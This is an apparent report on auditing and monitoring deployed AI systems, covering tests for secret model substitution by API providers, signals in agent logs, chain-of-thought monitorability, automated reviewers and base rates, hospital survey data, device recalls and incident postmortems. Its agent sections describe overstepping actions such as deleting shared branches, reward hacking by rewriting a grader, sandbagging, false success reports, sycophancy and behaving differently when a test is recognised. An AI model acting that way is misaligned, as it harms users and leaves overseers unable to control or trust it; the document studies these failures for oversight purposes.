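After an alarm, the auditor should repeat the tests that measure the specification. For the ward's language model, a nurse would apply the betting method to a random sample of the new reasons, and would need about 145 of them to detect a doubling of the error rate. This would be modest extra work at the survey's average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The nurse would still have to check some reasons between alarms to catch drift.

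A specification can also require a particular model. For example, a contract can require a certain version at full precision, and a substitution is then a violation even if the answers are just as good. But honest providers differ in temperature, default prompts and other settings, so the contract has to specify which of these may vary. *Testing for LLM response differences* raises the related problem that a test with enough samples will detect differences no user cares about. Its 2025 example is a question written with or without full stops in a statistician's initials. A test used for enforcement therefore needs a stated tolerance as well as a false-alarm rate.

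*API-TAIL* (2026) builds such a tolerance into a test for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the promised model locally under many legitimate settings, measures how surprising its answers normally are, and flags an endpoint if too many of its answers fall outside that range. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test detected substitution of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Model equality testing, adapted to allow for the same legitimate settings, detected no substitution in the comparison. But the new test failed completely in one of the 16 cases, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform.

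### What a provider can change without an alarm

A test based on the first token can miss changes that appear later in the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times. A new safety filter might also leave the response to the prompt "x" unchanged, even if it blocks half of the ward's requests. The test also misses changes made outside the endpoint it queries. The altered prompts behind Grok's incidents on X in 2025 were instructions for the version on that platform, so a test of the same model through a developer endpoint might not have detected them.

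Tests can also miss a change that affects only a small share of traffic. If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, ten test requests have a 35% chance of missing it. The provider might treat customers differently, in which case the auditor's account would not represent the hospital's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing model equality testing does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

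A monitor that compares each day only with the one before, as the survey of 189 endpoints did, can miss slow change. The remedy, as with the ward model's five small retrainings, is to compare with the original assessment as well.

A provider could also hide a change by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model, or by storing the old responses and returning them. Or it could make the test harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there, though not on OpenAI's own service. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to prevent monitoring.

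Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some test prompts secret, replacing them regularly and sending them from varied accounts so that they resemble ordinary traffic. If the secret prompts reveal a change that the public ones miss, the provider may have adapted to the public test. This makes cheating harder, but a provider can still cheat if it can identify the secret prompts.

A stronger proposal is attestation, in which protected hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact model and settings that produced it. An auditor could then check every answer against the assessed configuration. The provider has to cooperate and install the system correctly, and the infrastructure for this does not yet exist at commercial scale. An auditor who needs a high level of assurance could make attestation a condition of the audit. A hospital that rents a model and lacks that bargaining power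 will have to rely on outside tests.

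## Detecting deviations in the conduct of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a database or a command line. Suppose the hospital gives such tools to the language model behind the ward's list and asks it each morning to order any overdue blood tests for the listed patients. The agent looks up records, decides which tests are overdue, places the orders and reports what it did.

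The signals that reveal drift in a prediction model don't work well for AI agents. Two doctors might order different tests and both be right, so there is often no single correct answer to use as a label. In a morning's run of 30 steps, a wrong patient number at step 4 may do no damage until step 20. An agent can also do harm outside its task. If it orders every overdue test correctly but cancels another ward's orders to get an earlier slot at the laboratory, someone who checks only its own ward's orders will find nothing wrong.

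Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real examples in which the company's programming agent was trying to help but may have gone beyond what the user wanted. When one user asked it to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), it deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. When another asked it to cancel "my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

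An agent's specification therefore has to cover conduct as well as results. Anthropic's default specification lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversibly destroying data or skipping a review on shared systems. The hospital's specification might allow the agent to read the records of listed patients and order blood tests, and require it to ask before it cancels anything and to report accurately what it did.

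### Signals in an agent's records

| Signal | Possible deviation on the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent cancels an order | The same call can be right or wrong, depending on what staff asked for |
| Requests for permission | The agent asks to cancel orders more often than last month | Staff may approve without reading |
| Attempts to exceed the assigned scope | The agent tries to open the records of patients who are not on the list | Appears only where someone has defined the scope |
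| Written reasoning | The agent writes that it will guess a missing patient number | May be incomplete |
| Reports compared with logs | The agent reports twelve orders, but the log contains nine | Misses harmful actions that the agent reports accurately |
| User complaints | A nurse asks why a test never happened | Arrives late, and only if someone notices |

An approval in the log is weak evidence that a person judged the action acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% after 50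 requests, as one would expect if they had stopped reading. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

User reactions can help an auditor decide which records to read. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted after the user had waited for hours that it couldn't do the work. If violations are rare, most of the conversations found this way will still contain none.

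All these signals depend on accurate logs. Gans and Holden (2026) use a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* to show that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives and the agent can't predict which runs auditors will check.

### Monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the same institute, defines it more narrowly as how well monitors can catch an agent doing something undesirable.

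Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor. The same reviewer might catch 90% of one agent's deviations but only 60% of its successor's, because the successor writes down less of its reasoning. The hospital would then get fewer alarms and might conclude that the new agent behaves better. An auditor should therefore remeasure the detection rate after each update to the agent, even if the reviewer is unchanged. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) using such measurements to decide how much monitoring an agent needs.

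Much of the research concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring it but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought detected misbehaviour better than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

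That advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better basic training and some changes in model design improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In AISI's tests of models before release, Taylor and colleagues also found that many properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than they had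 expected.

Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's reasoning, because an agent's explanations could persuade the reviewer that a dangerous action is fine. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overeager actions. This is consistent with *Monitoring Monitorability*, because the two reviewers look for different things. A reviewer needs the request and the action to decide whether the ward's agent had permission to cancel an order, but it may need the reasoning to find out whether the agent guessed a patient number. Anthropic calls the two methods complementary.

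### How well automated reviewers find deviations

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave five AI models a set of agent transcripts that METR's staff had labelled. Some contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score. In one, an OpenAI model rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, and said so in its reasoning. Other transcripts contained sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

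OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and the best reviewers caught 71% to 81% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging result is less certain to carry over to real use, because researchers typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to fail and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

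AI reviewers do worse when they have to follow a whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three AI models with the majority verdict of three people on 200 cases from programming agents. The models agreed well with people on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have, damaged its working environment or used excessive resources. They had trouble judging whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI reviewer with human reviewers on agents that carry out transactions for customers, and found that the AI reviewer caught only about a fifth of the defects. The paper argues that companies should use the measured miss rate to correct their quality figures. If such a reviewer reports defects in 2% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true figure is about 10%.

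False reports of success are also hard to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five AI models as reviewers on customer-service tasks, with several sets of instructions. No model exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is chance, even with a full description of what the agent should have achieved. On a second set of tasks, the best score was 0.54, even though the reviewers were told that an agent that only reads data can't have changed anything. A fixed rule would suit that case better, because a program can flag any run that reports a change but contains only read requests.

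A reviewer may also accept the agent's point of view uncritically. Hall and Thompson recount that METR found its AI reviewer often did this when reading about 1,300 transcripts after the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when deviations are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, ten of which contain a deviation. If the reviewer detects 90% of deviations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs, far below the 5% in Hall and Thompson's test, it would flag about nine runs correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

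| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a deviation | 10 | 9 |
| Without a deviation | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. A person who spent ten minutes checking each alarm would need about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find the nine real cases. Perfect detection would add only one more true alarm, so the proportion of true alarms would barely change. For half of the alarms to be true, the reviewer would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one harmless run in 110,000.

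OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches from Hall and Thompson's work. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about one run in 30 contained misbehaviour. With ten deviations in a million runs, the same false-alarm rate would produce 50,000 false alarms.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate needs only the reviewer's two error rates:

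share of runs with a deviation = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer with 90% detection and 5% false alarms flags 8% of runs, about (8 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 3.5%, of the runs contain a deviation. This estimate fails when deviations are very rare. In the example of a million runs, where the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the reviewer would raise about 1,000 alarms even if there were no deviations. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 32, so nine extra alarms would not be noticeable.

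### A second review stage

A company can have a slower, more careful reviewer check each alarm before a person reads it. Anthropic does this for its programming agent, where a first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the same evidence. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real dangerous actions, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

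Applied to the million runs, those proportions would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 47 and keep eight of the nine true ones. One in seven of the remaining alarms would be true, and a person could read them all in a little over nine hours. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the false alarms left by a strict first stage are likely to be the hardest to dismiss.

The first stage should err towards raising an alarm, because the second can't recover anything the first missed. False alarms also cause little disruption in Anthropic's system. The agent usually needs only one retry, because it looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

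### Risk-weighted sampling

Reviewers can also reduce their work by focusing on alarms from runs that could do more harm. Suppose 50,000 of the million runs involve agents that can delete records or order drugs, and eight of the ten deviations occur there. On average, these runs produce about 50 false alarms and 7.2 true ones, and the other 950,000 produce about 950 false alarms and 1.8 true ones. A person who reads every alarm from the first group and a random tenth of the rest will read about 152 alarms instead of 1,009 and find 7.4 of the nine detected deviations on average.

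Reviewing the random tenth also tests the risk ranking, as random audits of low-risk systems do. Each deviation found there represents about ten in the whole low-risk group, so finding even two would suggest that this group contains more deviations than the high-risk one.

Sampling is unlikely to find the deviation that raised no alarm, which is somewhere among almost 999,000 runs. Even if a person read 1,000 runs without alarms, all from the high-risk group, the chance of finding it would be less than 2%. Companies therefore estimate how much a reviewer misses by testing it on deviations they have collected or created, and the results depend heavily on which deviations they choose.

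| Test of Anthropic's reviewer | Deviations | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous cases | 142 | 81% |

The last row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The real actions are the best guide to ordinary use, but there are only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. More examples of dangerous commands would not correct that error.

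### What companies find when they monitor their own agents

In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher reports that the company monitors 99.9% of its internal programming traffic with its most powerful models. The monitor receives everything the agent read, wrote and did, and the more severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor found misbehaviour such as agents trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or sandbagging in real use. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, check every run, which reduces the risk that the result depends on one model's blind spots.

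The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. One reader objected that this was a low bar. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate for such cases would probably be below 10%, but that would be weak evidence about deviations that employees don't notice. The researcher replied that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how much the system misses in open-ended real use.

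By October 2026, OpenAI had added more layers of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. It also offers monitoring to customers who build their own agents. Given the base rates, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* is right to tell these customers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

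These are companies' accounts of their own monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test specific claims, including that its monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent operating outside its developers' control, and are themselves trustworthy. A 99.9% coverage figure supports only the first claim, and only for programming.

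### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test might be more careful than in real use because it expects someone to grade it. It might also be less careful, because deleting an invented patient's record harms nobody. Test results can therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable.

Suppose the ward's agent deviates in 1% of real runs, but recognises 80% of tests and never deviates in those. In 1,000 test runs, the hospital would expect two deviations, both from the 200 tests that the agent didn't recognise. The hospital would then estimate a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. More realistic tests would make the estimate more accurate, because the agent would recognise fewer of them.

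Records of real use avoid most of this problem but have others. Some harm may already have happened by the time anyone reads them, the records are unlabelled, and serious deviations may be too rare to appear in a year of records. Testers can create rare and dangerous situations on purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke misbehaviour.

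An auditor can also compare test runs with real runs of similar tasks by having the same reviewer check both. If people confirm two deviations in 1,000 test runs and ten in 1,000 real ones, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The auditor should then rely on the higher figure and give a lower assurance level to any conclusion that rests on the tests alone, including those about dangerous situations that have never occurred at the hospital.

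## What surveys and field records show about monitoring in practice

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on stored or simulated data. Evidence about what organisations do with deployed systems comes from workshops, surveys, official registries and a few long-running studies. Medicine has the best records, because US hospitals answer an annual national survey about their software and manufacturers must report certain device failures to the FDA.

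### What practitioners find difficult

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues covers the widest range of organisations. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | Example on the ward | Difficulties that practitioners or papers reported |
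|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the list still catch 60% of transfers? | Missing baselines and labels |
| Operation | Does the list arrive on time? | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Do nurses understand and use the list? | Little knowledge of how users behave; surveys that users ignore |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the model? | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
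| Compliance | Does the hospital follow device law? | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Do patients across the region benefit? | No agreed measures; harms spread too thinly to appear in incident reports |

Without a baseline, a hospital that finds a catch rate of 58% can't tell whether the model has declined or was always that poor. Participants also wanted agreed thresholds for starting a review, and one said it was unclear what anyone should do once an anomaly appeared. Scattered logs make later investigations harder, because an investigator has to combine records from the model, the laboratory and the nurses' software to reconstruct what happened to one patient.

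Participants repeatedly raised the cost of monitoring, especially when it involves human reviewers or agents that work on long tasks. They suggested that some organisations avoid monitoring for this reason. Others lack staff with the right skills, which can leave them overconfident about what their monitoring covers.

The workshops did not settle how often monitoring should happen, how it differs from auditing, or whether it should depend on risk or on the particular use. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there were so many compliance failures.

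This is a qualitative study, so it can show which problems exist but not how common they are. NIST worked from notes rather than recordings, and many participants came by invitation. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

### How many hospitals check their models

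In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 edition of the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. According to MedTech Dive, they found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, published figures from the 2023 and 2024 surveys that separate hospitals checking most of their models from those checking only some. The figures cover hospitals whose models are integrated with their electronic health records, 1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024.

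| Check | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

In 2023, 73% of these hospitals checked at least a few models for bias, so the 44% that Nong and colleagues reported seems to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health overstated the gap when it wrote in a summary that less than half of hospitals evaluated bias.

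In 2024, 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they monitored models after introducing them, and only about 3% said they did not. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, an auditor has good reason to ask who would receive an alarm.

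Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, but included models outside the health record system. Of 1,752 hospitals with predictive models, 53% monitored most or all of them after introducing them. About 47% did all three checks on most models, and 33% did none of the checks on most models.

These figures may be too high, because only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% the year before. The analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, based on characteristics such as size and ownership, but they couldn't correct for any tendency of diligent hospitals to respond more often. If 53% of the hospitals that responded monitor most of their models but only 40% of the others do, the share among all hospitals is about 47%. The fall in the response rate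 could also explain part of the apparent improvement since 2023.

ASTP asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, not how often. A hospital that evaluated each model once after introducing it could therefore give the same answer as one that checks every day. The survey also provides little information about whether the evaluators were independent. In 74% of hospitals, several groups were accountable for evaluation, most often a special AI committee or department heads, but all the groups listed in the survey were internal. The percentages therefore measure monitoring more than auditing.

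More recent data cover only how widely hospitals use AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The 2024 monitoring figures concern predictive models, so they don't show whether anyone checks the notes and messages that generative tools write.

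*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that AI monitoring in radiology is often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback from users, occasional audits of past cases, and reports of harm. Even a well-equipped hospital may be late to focus on monitoring. The Mayo Clinic has introduced 17 of its own radiology algorithms since 2019, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, write that its increased focus on monitoring them is recent, and that few others have published practical experience.

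### What recalls reveal

A recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a product, is public evidence that something went wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

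The risk of a first recall was highest in the first year after clearance, when an estimated 3.4% of devices had one. Another 3.1% had a first recall in the following two years, and another 1.7% in the two years after that. These estimates account for devices too new to have a full record. The pattern supports the short initial audit intervals suggested earlier for new systems. It is weaker evidence about drift, because many early recalls may concern faults present at release.

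*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. This median does not measure how long faults went undetected, because a fault may have begun long after authorisation, and devices whose faults have not yet been found are excluded.

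Both studies looked for characteristics auditors could use to rank devices by risk. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Adjusting for other characteristics removed most of that gap. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall nearly three times as high for devices without reported validation. Missing validation is therefore a reasonable basis for an earlier audit, though the size of the extra risk is uncertain.

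Among the recalled devices, the most commonly reported problem was use the manufacturer did not expect, which affected 12 devices. Software faults affected 11, and wrong or unexpected output affected 10. An auditor who tests only the model would miss unexpected use, such as a maternity ward using a list designed for other patients.

Recall counts omit many failures. The easiest way to fix a faulty model is an ordinary software update, and Lee and colleagues had to leave out updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

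### What adverse-event reports miss

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Ren and colleagues searched these reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, so an auditor who took the absence of reports as a sign of safety would have misjudged those 22. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names.

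Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two types of product, blood glucose monitors and machines that identify microbes, accounted for 63% of the reports. The article also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this conflicts with its own table, where the four largest product types account for 82%. The two leading products may have more reports because they have more users or more conscientious manufacturers, not because they are less safe. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

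The reports also lack the details needed to investigate drift. None gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Without dates and places, an investigator can't tell whether errors began after an update or cluster in one kind of hospital.

More complete forms would not solve the main problem, because drift seldom appears as a single event. Suppose the ward model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of going to intensive care, and 65 go. No single prediction was clearly wrong, so no nurse has a malfunction to report. The error appears only when someone compares many predictions with their outcomes. Babic and colleagues likewise conclude that the FDA's categories don't work well for changes in the patient population or poor performance in particular groups.

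Reports become even less reliable when no person sees the cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist, which would remove the usual comparison between the AI's reading and the radiologist's. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. This would produce the labels that a registry of complaints can't provide.

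### Models that declined and models that held steady

Long-running studies of individual models can measure drift directly, but there are few of them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most studies of performance over time use research datasets instead of records from live systems, where data may arrive later or in a different form. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months.

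Kopanitsa followed four live systems, including the intensive-care model described earlier, and performance declined in all of them. Three other live models held steady. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* covers a model that predicts how long an operation will last. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes an alarm that warns when hospital patients may deteriorate. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts emergency visits by people with cancer. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a longer but artificial test, in which researchers applied an unchanged 2016 model to later health surveys.

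| Prediction | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kopanitsa's four systems | Live use, 18 to 24 months | Calibration slopes fell from about 1 to between 0.69 and 0.89; AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Length of an operation | Live use, 10 months | No measurable decline |
| Patient deterioration | Live use; planned evaluation to January 2025, informal extension to September | Stable; 60% of top-level alerts were correct, against 16% for the standard score |
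| Emergency visits by cancer patients | Live use at one US medical centre | Consistent with earlier tests |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016 model applied to surveys up to 2024 | AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850; actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of the number predicted |

Where models declined, calibration usually worsened more than ranking. In Kopanitsa's study, the average calibration slope had fallen by 0.08 after three months, and the average AUROC by only 0.01. The exception was a radiology model that lost more ranking ability and less calibration than the others. Missing inputs were clearly associated with worse calibration in all four systems, but changes in patients' demographics were not.

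These mixed results are not enough to estimate what share of deployed models drift. All three reports of stable performance came from teams that had developed or introduced the model, and such teams may be less inclined to publish a decline. Kopanitsa excluded systems that engineers had retrained or adjusted, so that study covers only unmodified models. Ten months may also be too short for drift to appear, although the operations study did include the yearly change of hospital staff, a fair test of one common disturbance.

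Drift can affect decisions that don't use the model directly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration also uses to track how many high-risk patients receive palliative care. Suppose 300 of 1,000 high-risk patients receive it, and drift then adds to the high-risk group 500 healthier people who don't need it. The rate drops from 30% to 20% although nobody's care has changed. An auditor should therefore check which other statistics depend on a model's output.

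None of these studies measured whether monitoring prevented harm. The team behind the cancer model checked its inputs and outputs while waiting 30 days for each outcome, but the model might have stayed accurate without those checks. A hospital group could test whether monitoring helps by introducing it on wards in random order, much as OSHA chose workplaces for inspection at random. If the group collected outcomes on every ward from the start, it could compare wards with and without monitoring on how long deviations lasted and how many patients the models missed.

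## Incidents: how deviations were found and how long it took

Surveys show how many hospitals monitor their models, but not what happens between the start of a deviation and its repair. A few AI companies have published that sequence of events for their own failures. For each failure, an auditor can ask whether more frequent audits, a better signal, or faster action on a signal someone already had would have shortened the time to repair.

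### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

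OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results and launched. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

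OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's release tests measured it. The metrics in the trial with users included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to please people could be expected to do well. An auditor should check that a release test measures more than what the training rewarded.

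More frequent audits would have made little difference. Even a weekly audit would have had less than a 50% chance of falling within the three days before OpenAI itself noticed the problem. A sycophancy test would have given a better signal, and OpenAI decided to add one to its release process.

Acting on the testers' unease would also have worked, and OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. That was harder to know beforehand, because testers may also have misgivings about versions that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often this happens. OpenAI has committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when the metrics look good. A less restrictive rule would be to hold the launch for a few days while someone writes a test for whatever is bothering the testers.

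### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, answers from Anthropic's Claude models got worse although nobody had retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave some users worse answers. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

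A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic fixed or reversed the faults on its own service between 2 and 16 September,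 and its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

Ordinary quality tests had little chance of detecting the misrouting because it affected so few requests. Suppose the right servers give a bad answer to 10% of requests and the wrong ones to 30%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of bad answers rises only from 10% to 10.16%.

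| Answers that the monitor grades | Rate of bad answers | Graded answers until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 10.16% | about 210,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 13.2% | about 570 |
| Misrouted requests only | 30% | about 20 |

The last column uses the betting method described earlier, with a tolerated rate of 10% and the best constant bet. Running the same test more often would have used up graded answers faster without making each one more informative. Grading each type of server separately would have helped far more, for the same reason that a hospital should check patients over 80 separately. An outside customer using log-probability tracking could not have divided the traffic this way and would have struggled to notice a fault affecting fewer than one request in 100.

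Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Both steps are necessary. The traffic change on 29 August involved no new model, so tests run only before model releases would not have caught it.

A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had unintentionally hidden the deeper fault in choosing the next word. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. An auditor could reasonably treat the removal of any safeguard or workaround as a reason for new tests, even if the change looks like routine cleanup.

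### The altered Grok prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for the version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that replies to users on X. For a few hours that day, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. One user who received such a reply had asked only about a baseball player's statistics.

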